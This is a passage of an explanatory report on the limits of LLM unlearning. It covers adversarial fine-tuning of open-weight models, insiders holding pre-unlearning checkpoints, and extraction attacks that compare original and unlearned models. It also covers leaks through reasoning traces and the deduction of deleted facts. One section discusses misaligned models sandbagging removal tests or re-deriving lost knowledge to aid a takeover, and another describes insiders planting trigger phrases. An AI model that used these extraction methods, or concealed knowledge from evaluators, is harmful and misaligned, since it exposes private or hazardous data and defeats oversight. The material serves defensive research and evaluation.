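Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with. A determined attacker could presumably have improved those models too, so the study probably errs on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

A more serious gap is that Wallace and colleagues didn't train gpt-oss on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered from its training data. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised the model's capability further. They do offer some indirect evidence that it wouldn't help much. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of gpt-oss's biology datasets, yet the model performed about as well on general and biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in the same way. But that comparison only tests the effect of having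 less biology data. It doesn't show how much an attacker who had the most hazardous documents could gain by training the model on them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a new model only with those already public. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They therefore recommend also judging a model's absolute capability.

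Few other developers have published such tests. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developers were known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. It doesn't count Inkling, which the American AI company Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts the model at about a trillion parameters. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

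*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous capabilities. The variants remained comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. This test appears narrower than OpenAI's, because the company doesn't describe training the variants to become better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores or attacker's budget. The company says that refusals aren't a lasting safeguard once the weights are public, and it considers filtering a promising but unproven way to keep specialist knowledge out of a model.

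The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, would require worst-case fine-tuning tests before any open-weight release. It would also have developers consider other changes a downloader could make, including pruning, quantization and merging with another model. The published tests of gpt-oss and Inkling focus on fine-tuning.

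## Insiders with the model from before unlearning

A developer that never releases its weights still has to decide whether to keep the model from before unlearning. If it keeps the file, anyone who can open or steal it has a model that never went through unlearning.

Insiders may have other useful material too:

| Material | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| Pre-unlearning model | Question it directly, or compare it with the unlearned one |
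| Forget set | Read the deleted data, or retrain the unlearned model on it |
| Unlearning recipe | Choose an attack that reverses that particular method |
| Internal versions with fewer safeguards | Ask questions that the public service would block |
| Influence over training | Weaken the unlearning, or prepare a way around it in advance |

Knowing the recipe can save an attacker a lot of searching. For example, an attacker has to know which layer RMU corrupted before resetting it, as Hu and colleagues did.

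### Staff, contractors and thieves

Staff have lasting access, and some of them can change how the company trains its models. Their employer knows who they are and can record what they do. Contractors usually query a model through an internal tool and have no access to the weights, but another company often hires and vets them. Thieves can't influence training, but once they have copied the weights, no access control restricts what they do with the copy. A thief who takes only the unlearned model is in the same position as someone who downloaded open weights.

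Theft by a well-resourced government is hard to rule out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August disclosures, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the company, which makes the Claude models, treats nation states as out of scope for the security of its model weights.

Brief access to a pre-unlearning model may be enough for an insider to preserve the deleted knowledge. According to thezvi, a small number of contractors found a way to get an API key for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, and could use it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger's main worry was distillation. An insider who questioned a pre-unlearning model for long enough could likewise train a second model on its answers about the deleted subject, and keep that model after losing access to the first.

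### Why a second model gives the data away

Suppose a clinic publishes that 12 of its patients have a rare disease. One patient asks the clinic to delete his record, and the next published figure is 11. The clinic correctly calculated the second figure without his record, but anyone who has both figures and knows whose record was deleted can tell that he had the disease.

The usual definition of unlearning doesn't cover this problem. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, give a standard version, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. For any set *B* of possible weights, it requires that

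$$P(\text{unlearned} \in B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{retrained} \in B) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how far the two may differ, and exact unlearning makes both zero. The original model appears nowhere in the definition, so even exact unlearning offers no guarantee against someone who still has it.

Researchers have exploited this gap since at least 2021, mostly with image classifiers and similar networks. Qian and colleagues sort the attacks by what they reveal. Membership inference tells the attacker whether a particular item was in the training data before the deletion. In one version, the attacker trains stand-in models on similar data to learn how a model's predictions about an item change once the item is deleted. Some versions need only the label that each model predicts.

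Reconstruction attacks recover the item itself and often require both sets of weights. A gradient shows how training on an item would move the weights, so the attacker can search for an input whose gradient matches the difference between the two models' weights. Only one of the papers Qian and colleagues list under these two-version attacks dealt with language models.

### Extracting text after exact unlearning

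The clearest test on language models is in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. The attacker has the models from before and after unlearning, knows how each deleted passage begins, and tries to recover the rest. In a medical record, the known beginning might be the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit.

Wu and colleagues think of unlearning as fine-tuning in reverse, since training the unlearned model on the forget set would turn it back into something like the original. They therefore treat the original model's next-token probabilities as a blend:

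$$p_{\text{original}} \propto p_{\text{unlearned}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\lambda}$$

Here *q* is the distribution of the deleted text, and λ, between 0 and 1, reflects how thoroughly the original had learned it. Taking logarithms and solving for *q* gives the guidance formula, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which token scores highest:

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{unlearned}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

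Setting *w* to 0 gives the unlearned model, and setting it to 1 gives the original. The attack uses a value above 1, which exaggerates whatever information is in the original but not in the unlearned model.

In an invented patient record, the next word is the diagnosis. The original model gives "migraine" a probability of 0.30 and "epilepsy" 0.20, so on its own it writes "migraine". The unlearned model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. With *w* = 2, each word's score is the square of its original probability divided by its new one, which is 0.225 for "migraine" and 0.8 for "epilepsy". The attacker therefore picks "epilepsy", the word that lost most of its probability during unlearning.

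The formula can also pick nonsense. If a meaningless token's probability fell from one in ten million to one in a quadrillion, it would score 10 and beat both diagnoses. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that the original model found reasonably likely:

$$p_{\text{original}}(v) \ge \gamma \max_{u}\, p_{\text{original}}(u)$$

They set γ to 0.00001. In the example, the most likely word has a probability of 0.30, so the cut-off is three in a million, which excludes the meaningless token.

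For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on all the data and a second copy on all but a random tenth. The second model is an exact unlearning of that tenth of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of deleted passages for which each approach reproduced the missing part in full.

| Data and model | Unlearned model alone | Original alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
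| MUSE news articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Invented patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The first column is a good control because the unlearned models had not trained on these passages, so guesswork accounts for at most 1.3% of them. Recovering more than that depends on the attacker having the original model.

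The gain from comparing the two models varies widely. The comparison more than doubled extraction from Phi-1.5 on the news articles and nearly tripled it on the biology papers. Llama had memorised the news articles much better, and there the original model alone produced 38 of the 44 points. Wu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as they trained the original for longer. The attack is most useful on text that the original has partly memorised, because an attacker hardly needs the second model when the original has memorised the text well.

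The WMDP rows don't cover hazardous knowledge, because the text came from general biology papers in the benchmark's retain set. The patient records are artificial. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 of them in the format doctors use for visit notes. An attacker who reconstructed real records this way would get about a fifth of them completely right, but wouldn't know which ones.

The experiments also give the attacker an unusually clean comparison, since the two models share a starting point and training settings and differ almost only in the forget set. A real provider would probably add new data while removing the old. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, extraction fell only slightly. A new version built on a different base model would be a harder test of the attack.

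The size of the forget set made little difference either. This counts against Liu's suggestion of batching erasure requests until the next scheduled retraining. Batching saves money, but the attacker already names the person they want in the prompt, so deleting a hundred other people's data on the same day may not protect that person much.

Adding random noise to the training updates worked better as a defence. With enough noise in the second model, comparing the two models gave the attacker little more than the original alone did. But the second model then performed barely better on the retained data than it had before any fine-tuning. No change to the second model can reduce extraction below what the attacker gets from the original, so this defence could at best have brought the extraction rate for Llama's news articles back down to 38%.

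### Who else may have kept a copy

People outside the company can have the same advantage. If a developer released the original weights and later answers an erasure request by publishing a cleaned version, anyone who kept the original can compare the two. Wu and colleagues point out that people often save old snapshots to fine-tune.

The attackers in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* don't have the model from before unlearning, which is realistic if that model has only ever run on the operator's machines. Their attacks show that attackers don't always need it. In one attack, the attacker uses the unlearned image classifier and a few training samples to train small comparison models. The differences in the final layer's weights then indicate which class of image the classifier has unlearned, but not the images themselves.

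For hosted models, Wu and colleagues suggest that someone who tried to extract data before an update may have saved the model's next-token scores and can reuse them afterward. Saved scores should be less useful than a saved model, because each set depends on the text that came before it. In the diagnosis example, the original model produced "migraine", so the attacker would have saved scores for the words that follow "migraine". Once the comparison points to "epilepsy", the attacker has no old scores for the rest of the sentence. The results in the table come from attacks that could query both models at every step. An API that returns only text would prevent this attack.

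Customers of fine-tuning services are easier to overlook. A private copy that a customer fine-tuned last year is built on last year's model, so unlearning the current model does not change it. Unless the provider retires or unlearns each such copy, the customer can keep querying it.

### What unlearning can't promise against insiders

Someone who has the original model and wants hazardous knowledge can ask that model directly, without comparing it with the unlearned one. If it refuses, they can use the jailbreaks and refusal-removing edits that work on ordinary models. A developer therefore can't honestly claim that unlearning keeps hazardous knowledge from people with this access, however good the method is. Insiders also have no use for neuron resetting, which requires the original model they can already query.

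With personal data, comparing the two models does give the attacker something extra, but the original model is still the main source of what the attacker recovers in several of Wu and colleagues' tests. They also used exact unlearning, which is the strongest form. Switching to it from an approximate method would take a lot of compute and wouldn't have stopped this attack, but deleting the original model would have. For this class of attacker, whether the developer keeps old checkpoints and who can access them matter more than the unlearning method.

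Deleting the original model can be hard because a training run leaves many copies. These may include intermediate checkpoints, backups, compressed versions for cheaper hardware, and smaller models trained on the original's answers. Any of them may contain the data. The developer may also have good reasons to keep a copy, such as reverting to it if the update causes problems or giving approved researchers an unrestricted model, as Li and colleagues suggested for WMDP. Tiwary and colleagues' method of hiding refusals requires the original to run continuously.

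Testing is a weaker reason to keep the original model. Calculating a recovery fraction requires the original model's score, and some of the best attacks need its weights, but a developer can run those tests and save the results before deleting the model. Testing first and then deleting seems better for an erasure request. If the developer deliberately keeps an unrestricted model, the remaining protection is ordinary security: limiting who has access, logging their queries, and making the weights hard to copy.

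### Contractors who worked without the filters

Far more people can have special access than the word "insider" suggests. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, includes an example that concerns filters rather than unlearning. Anthropic had not tried to remove the knowledge in question from the models, and nobody ran a recovery attack.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

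The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors did so poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance in red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave.

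Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent in that period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. The search therefore found little sign of misuse among so many conversations, though this result depends on one model's ability to recognise misuse. thezvi reports that Anthropic's main concern was that other gaps like this one might exist.

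The same model had different safeguards for different users, and tens of thousands of people had access with weaker safeguards. A company that tests unlearning only through its public service would not learn what such people can get from the model.

Unlearning cannot be switched off with a flag, but a company that also keeps the original model for approved users needs an access system that determines which model each user reaches. An incorrectly set flag in that system could give 50,000 contractors access to the original.

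### Tampering with training

Some insiders can interfere before unlearning begins. The simplest sabotage is to leave documents out of the forget set, or to put copies of them among the data the model should keep. The unlearned model would then retain the material, and a test built from the same incomplete forget set might not reveal it. Exact unlearning is no safer, because retraining removes only what the developer excludes from the training data.

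An accident at Anthropic suggests that such a change could go unnoticed for a long time. The company had meant to keep a set of research transcripts out of its training data, but according to the passages that thezvi quotes, the filters were misconfigured and nobody noticed for several model generations. Some copies were also hard to catch because people had duplicated the files before the researchers added the marker text that identifies them. Someone who wanted to keep material in a model could deliberately cause the same failure with a small change to a settings file.

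An insider who chooses what to delete can also expose other people. Qian and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker ranks training items by how easily an outsider could tell that the model was trained on them, then has the provider delete the most exposed ones. The remaining items then become easier to detect. Whoever processes erasure requests could do this, and perhaps so could someone who submits enough requests under different names. The attacker also needs the weights. The study used other kinds of neural network, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models.

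In a more elaborate method, an insider who can add training data plants a trigger by teaching the model to associate an unusual phrase with the material they want to preserve. Unlearning trains on ordinary text about the subject and might leave that association intact, so the insider could later type the phrase into the public chat window and get the answer. Researchers have tried this on image generators, with an attacker who chooses in advance which concepts should survive. Having to choose in advance limits the danger, because an insider can easily guess that a developer will someday remove hazardous biology but can't know which private individuals will ask for erasure.

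Detecting any of this depends on records of who changed what. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, but thezvi's review describes the progress so far as marginal.

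## The unlearned model reasoning on its own

An unlearned model can bring deleted knowledge back while answering an ordinary question, without anyone attacking it. It may write down a fact that unlearning had only suppressed, deduce the fact from others that the developer chose to keep, or read it in a prompt, a document or a search result. The first is a failure of the unlearning method, but even a perfect method, such as retraining without the forget set, wouldn't prevent the other two.

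### Facts that surface in the reasoning trace

Researchers designed most unlearning methods for models that answer directly, and evaluated the methods by checking only the final answer. This evaluation can miss a fact that appears only in a reasoning model's trace.

*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) extends TOFU to test this. TOFU has no reasoning traces, so the researchers created them. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 4,000 questions to ask about a real author, and collected the traces that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced in reply. GPT-4o then used these as a guide to write a trace for each original question about an invented author. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on the questions, traces and answers, and applied several unlearning methods to it.

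The table gives results for a forget set of two authors. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more forgetting, and combine several measures of how little the model's text still resembles the original. For reasoning traces, the comparison is step by step and includes a judgment from GPT-4o.

| Unlearning method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces |
|---|---|---|
| Train the answer to be "I don't know", ignore the trace | 0.92 | 0.08 |
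| Train both to be "I don't know" | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Train the trace to reason its way to "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent on answers only | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent on traces only | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The first row shows the clearest leak. That model had learned to end with "I don't know", but its reasoning traces still contained the facts it left out of its answers. A provider could hide the traces from chat users, but the knowledge would still be in the model.

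Gradient ascent on the traces made the model forget more of its answers than gradient ascent on the answers themselves, perhaps because the model could no longer reach them by reasoning. This advantage didn't hold with 20 authors to forget, when the answer scores were 0.33 for training on traces and 0.58 for training on answers.

The scores don't measure the share of knowledge removed, and a model that had never seen the invented authors wouldn't score 1. The model's answers already contained about 40% of the wording of the correct answers before the researchers trained it on those authors.

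Turning the reasoning off can also reveal forgotten facts. Yoon, Jeung and No forced models to begin with an empty trace, or with a short one saying that the question needed little thought. One model, trained to say "I don't know" in both its trace and its answer, seemed to have forgotten everything after four passes of training, but it still gave much of the forgotten material when it had to skip the reasoning. This attack requires control over how the reply begins, which anyone with the weights has. A provider could also expose the material by accident if it tested unlearning only with reasoning on and then offered a faster mode without it.

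Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, looked for leaks on WMDP in versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini read each reasoning trace and counted it as a leak if it added relevant facts, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. The table's last column gives the average score on two mathematics tests and one science test.

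| Model | Correct answers | Leaking traces | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 8B, RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B, R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 14B, RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 14B, R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

RMU brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the judge still flagged between a fifth and a third of the traces as leaks. This doesn't show that the models knew a third of the answers, because the judge's definition of a leak is broad. Before unlearning, the judge flagged more traces than there were correct answers. A model with no knowledge of the subject could also rule out an implausible option by common sense, and the study has no such model for comparison.

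Wang and colleagues propose R²MU, which has the model reason about passages from the forget set, then scrambles the hidden states of the resulting reasoning traces, as RMU does for ordinary text. Another loss term keeps the hidden states on worked mathematics problems near their original values. Without that term, the Llama model scored zero on all three reasoning tests.

A trace can also be free of leaks because it is gibberish. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applied R²MU to a model trained on R-TOFU. On at least 95% of questions about the forgotten authors, the model's reasoning collapsed, typically into repeated words, and it never reached an answer. This is consistent with the good mathematics scores, because the collapse happened on forgotten subjects. But it reveals which subjects were forgotten, as refusals did in Au and colleagues' experiments.

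REDaCT, the method Maccoby and Wang propose, uses a small classifier to check the trace sentence by sentence, without changing the model's weights. When the classifier finds a leak, the system cuts the trace at that point, inserts a vector trained to steer the model towards refusing, and lets the model continue. With 20 authors to forget, none of the answers leaked, and the traces scored 0.983 out of 1 for forgetting. In the same test, gradient ascent on the traces kept the facts out of only 19% of answers. REDaCT made replies to the forget-set questions take 5.9% longer and barely affected other questions.

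These results look somewhat better than they should, because the classifier had trained on the model's traces for the main test's questions. Maccoby and Wang also tried new questions that each drew on several forgotten facts. No answers leaked there either, though the trace score fell to 0.921 on the smallest forget set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the classifier's training sentences, wrote the new questions and did most of the grading, so a kind of leak it tends to miss could have gone unnoticed throughout.

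The classifier flagged a leak in the first trace for each of the 400 forget-set questions, so the knowledge was still in the weights. REDaCT therefore supports only the kind of claim a provider can make for a filter on a hosted model.

### Deducing a deleted fact

A model may really have lost a fact and still know enough to work it out. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this with invented families. Suppose a provider removes the fact that Nora's child is Tom, and the model still knows the following:

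- Tom's mother is Nora
- Nora's husband is Paul
- Tom's father is Paul
- Tom's sister is Ida
- Ida's mother is Nora

The first of these is the deleted fact in other words. The two facts about Paul also lead back to it, by a rule that Wu and colleagues include in their set:

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

With Nora as *X*, Tom as *Y* and Paul as *Z*, the rule implies that Tom is Nora's child. The two facts about Ida imply the same thing, because Tom and his sister have the same mother. To keep the model from recalling or deducing this, the provider has to remove "Tom's mother is Nora", one of the facts about Paul and one of the facts about Ida. It might have to make the model forget whom Nora married, though nobody asked for that.

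Wu and colleagues' dataset has 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 other biographical facts and 48 rules. Removing one fact permanently could require removing more than ten. The researchers trained four models on the data, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time.

Each result has two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts the method removed from a set whose deletion would block every route, with no unnecessary facts in the set. If several such sets exist, recall uses the one the method came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept.

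No method scored 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest. When it forgot one relationship with recall of at least 0.8, the model kept an average of 77% of the other facts in the dataset. Removing only the relationship, while leaving the model able to deduce it from other facts, did little damage.

A recall of 0.8 is a lenient target, because the deleted fact stays deducible until recall reaches 1. If a method removed "Tom's mother is Nora", "Ida's mother is Nora" and the fact about Nora's child, it would have made three of the four necessary deletions, for a recall of 0.75, but the model could still find Tom through Paul.

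These rules don't hold for every family. Paul may have had Tom with an earlier wife, in which case the deduction through him gives the wrong answer. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that real facts often make others likely without strictly implying them. A strong guess about a private person may be enough to cause harm. They also warn that a model may never have known a fact well, which can make unlearning look more effective than it was.

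### Newer models and the cost of blocking every route

*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, by a separate team (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026), reports the most recent test. It uses Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, both much larger than the models in the 2024 study, and asks about Harry Potter characters, who appeared in the models' original training data. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that they have the same parents, which implies that they are siblings.

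For each model, the team selected the 100 facts with the most routes leading back to them. They searched a reference map of the novels and found 3,197 routes for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma, about 30 per fact.

A provider wouldn't have such a map for most subjects, so the team's method, DUMIC, searches the model itself. It prompts the model for related facts and checks its hidden states for names missing from its replies. It gives each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident about it, and looks for the set of facts with the lowest total weight that blocks all the routes it has found. This is a minimum cut problem, like choosing which roads to close to cut one town off from another.

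The table shows the results for gradient ascent. In the blocked-routes column, 0 means the routes are as usable as before, and 1 means every route contains a fact the model no longer gives correctly or has no confidence in. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 0.90 and Gemma 0.81 on the reasoning test.

| Model | Facts deleted | Routes blocked | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
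| Qwen3.5-27B | The 100 targets | 0.80 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 71% | 0.87 |
| Gemma4-31B | The 100 targets | 0.55 | 89% | 0.74 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

Deleting only the target facts already blocked many of the routes by which the model could deduce them, because unlearning one fact damages others close to it. But this side effect is unreliable. In the Qwen experiments that trained only a LoRA adapter, three of the five unlearning methods scored below zero, which means the model became more confident about the supporting facts.

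Deleting all the supporting facts badly damaged Gemma. Deleting only the minimum cut avoided that damage but left many routes for inferring the targets. On Qwen, the minimum cut blocked nearly all the routes but also changed a quarter of the model's answers about nearby facts. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for blocked routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, probably because the search missed more routes for the extra targets.

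Both studies check whether the supporting facts survive unlearning, but not how often the model combines them. A current reasoning model can easily combine two facts about a family. A longer chain of inference is harder because the model must first think of the right facts, but a long reasoning trace lets it try many.

### Learning a fact that no document states

Deleting every document that states a fact may not stop a model from learning it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place they called City 50337. Each distance puts the place on a circle around the known city, and circles around several cities cross at one point, in this case Paris. None of the training examples named Paris. To make the task harder, the researchers left out cities within 2,000 kilometres of Paris and added random errors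 to the distances.

They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each place. Asked what city the number stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They had no distances in the prompt and wrote no reasoning before they answered. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 examples in its prompt essentially failed. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training.

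Another task used tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and each training example gave only the results of individual tosses. The probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave for the two biases identified the right coin in 22 of 24 training runs. GPT-4's probabilities did so in all eight of its runs, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

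Even exact unlearning may not remove a fact, because a model retrained without any document that states the fact may still learn it from hints in the others. For example, if each document gives the distance from an unnamed city to a known one, no single distance reveals the unnamed city, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would keep them all.

The experiment made the inference easier than usual, because the training data was almost all hints and the answers were five of the best-known cities in the world. Results on more complex tasks were unreliable. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later training data. Neither paper is a good guide to what the much stronger models of late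 2026 can infer.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning can't by itself stop a model from helping with a forbidden subject, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Its example is a model made to forget tigers. The model defines a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, and a tiger as a cat that is big and striped. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what cats and stripes are, so a user can describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it.

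In symbols, if $M$ is the original model and $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one, then for a question *x* about the forgotten subject, some added context makes

$$\hat{M}(\text{context} + x) \approx M(x)$$

The developer could prevent this by removing knowledge of stripes too, but the model needs it to recognise a zebra. A specialist subject likewise depends on school science that the developer wants to keep. The argument applies equally to exact unlearning and to a model that was never trained on the subject. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters to catch attempts to reintroduce the knowledge, but expect those filters to be imperfect.

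They offer no experiment, though any model that can follow a new definition illustrates the point. How much this matters depends on how much the user has to supply. One sentence is enough to reintroduce the concept of a tiger, but restoring a specialist subject might take hundreds of pages, and a user who already has those pages gains less from a model that can read them. The danger is greater if the model can find the pages itself or apply them in ways the user couldn't.

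Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to hazardous and other forbidden knowledge and explicitly leave privacy aside. But a search tool can also undermine an erasure request, because the model may find the person's details on a web page that unlearning does not remove.

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether models can use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's biology forget set, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert working alone and trivial for one who had the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Since the abstract made the questions so easy, this is evidence that the models could read about the subject, but not that they could do anything difficult with what they read.

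Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even when given the abstract, but only while their weights were unchanged. No defence held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the subject and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues note that people can use a search engine without a model, so a model that only looks things up may add little danger. They also see a use for this weakness in a hosted model. A provider could train one model without the hazardous material, keep the material in a database, and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. An insider would then have no unrestricted model to take, though the provider would have to protect the database.

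### Removing facts from a misaligned model

An ordinary model that deduces a deleted fact is only answering a question. Roger, who worked with Deeb to design the retraining test on split facts, is also concerned about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a model would be an attacker in the full sense because it would have its own aim.

In his 2024 post, Roger argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would require particular knowledge, and that a takeover attempt would be harder for a model without it. With a reliable method of removal, a developer could train one capable model and make versions of it that lack different sets of facts. Unlike an instruction or a refusal, missing knowledge limits a model whether or not it behaves well.

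The developer would have to verify that the facts were gone, and questioning a misaligned model is a poor test. A model that retains the facts can deliberately answer as if it didn't, which is called sandbagging, and its wrong answers will look the same as those of a model that has lost them.

In the retraining test, the evaluator trains the model on a random half of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asks about the other half. Training directly changes the weights to make correct answers more likely, so it should make the model try to answer. To keep hiding the remaining facts, the model would have to answer correctly about the first half and falsely about the second, but the random split gives it little basis for treating them differently. Roger therefore expects the test to be fairly robust to sandbagging.

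The test would be much less reliable on a model that resists fine-tuning. Roger imagines a method that hides knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, and that also withstands retraining. The test would find nothing even though the knowledge was still in the weights. He considered this unlikely to be a practical problem, because every defence against fine-tuning that he knew of in 2024 had failed when someone varied the attack. Xiao and colleagues' more resistant method now gives the concern more weight.

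The test needs unrelated facts, so it also wouldn't work on Nora's family, where training on half the relationships could teach the model the rest.

### Which facts a capable model can work out again

The main objection to Roger's proposal is that a capable model may re-derive what it lost. A reader of his post raised the possibility that cutting all knowledge of Harry Potter out of a model might leave a gap in the exact shape of what was removed, which a little training on related text could quickly fill. The reader suggested that this would make the retraining test too strict. Roger disagreed, because a misaligned model might also detect the gap and use it to reconstruct the answers.

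In one example, a developer replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. A model that noticed the pattern could recover the truth by reversing each answer. To prevent this, the false facts would have to be inconsistent enough that the model couldn't tell which of its beliefs were wrong.

Some facts resist derivation however capable the model is. A model produces its trace from its weights, the prompt and some random numbers. Let *W* be the unlearned weights and *Y* the deleted fact. For any given prompt,

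$$I(\text{trace};\,Y) \le I(W;\,Y)$$

where *I* is again mutual information. Reasoning can bring out information that is already in the weights or the prompt, but it can't create information about *Y*. If neither contains any, a longer trace only produces more guesses.

If an unlearned model has to infer a person's year of birth from 100 equally likely years, it lacks log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. If it still has the mother's year of birth, and this narrows the range to 20 equally likely years, it lacks about 4.3 bits, and its best guess has a one in 20 chance of being right. More intelligence doesn't improve those odds unless the model has other information that bears on the date.

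The hardest facts for an unlearned model to deduce are arbitrary ones with few links to anything else, such as exact dates, passwords, the names of private individuals, and experimental results that theory doesn't predict. Mathematical theorems are at the other extreme, because a sufficiently capable model can prove them again from the axioms no matter how thoroughly a developer removed them. Family relationships are in between, since whether a model can deduce one depends on which others it kept.

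The same distinction applies to skills. Python's syntax is a set of conventions that nobody could deduce, but a programmer might reinvent recursion, in which a function calls itself. In 2024, Roger thought language models couldn't reinvent recursion, especially without space to write out their working. Reasoning models have that space, so his judgement may no longer hold.

Roger accepts that some knowledge isn't worth trying to remove and that models will be able to rediscover more as they improve. He expects removal to help most with early, powerful systems and doesn't expect it to protect against a radically superintelligent one. He still sees some benefit in removing knowledge that a model could rediscover with enough thought, because the model would first have to do the thinking.

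A model may be able to look up a fact that it can't deduce. For example, it can't reason its way to a stranger's date of birth, but it may find it with one search. A developer who removes such facts from the weights also has to keep them out of the documents and search results that the model can read.

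## Comparing the attackers and matching them to claims

A successful attack refutes an unlearning claim only if the claim covers someone who could carry out the attack. The table shows which adversary classes could carry out each of nine kinds of attack. "Yes" means the class's ordinary access is enough, "No" means it isn't, and any other entry is a condition that has to hold first. Retraining with full control means choosing the loss function, learning rate and text, and customers of OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services can't control all three.

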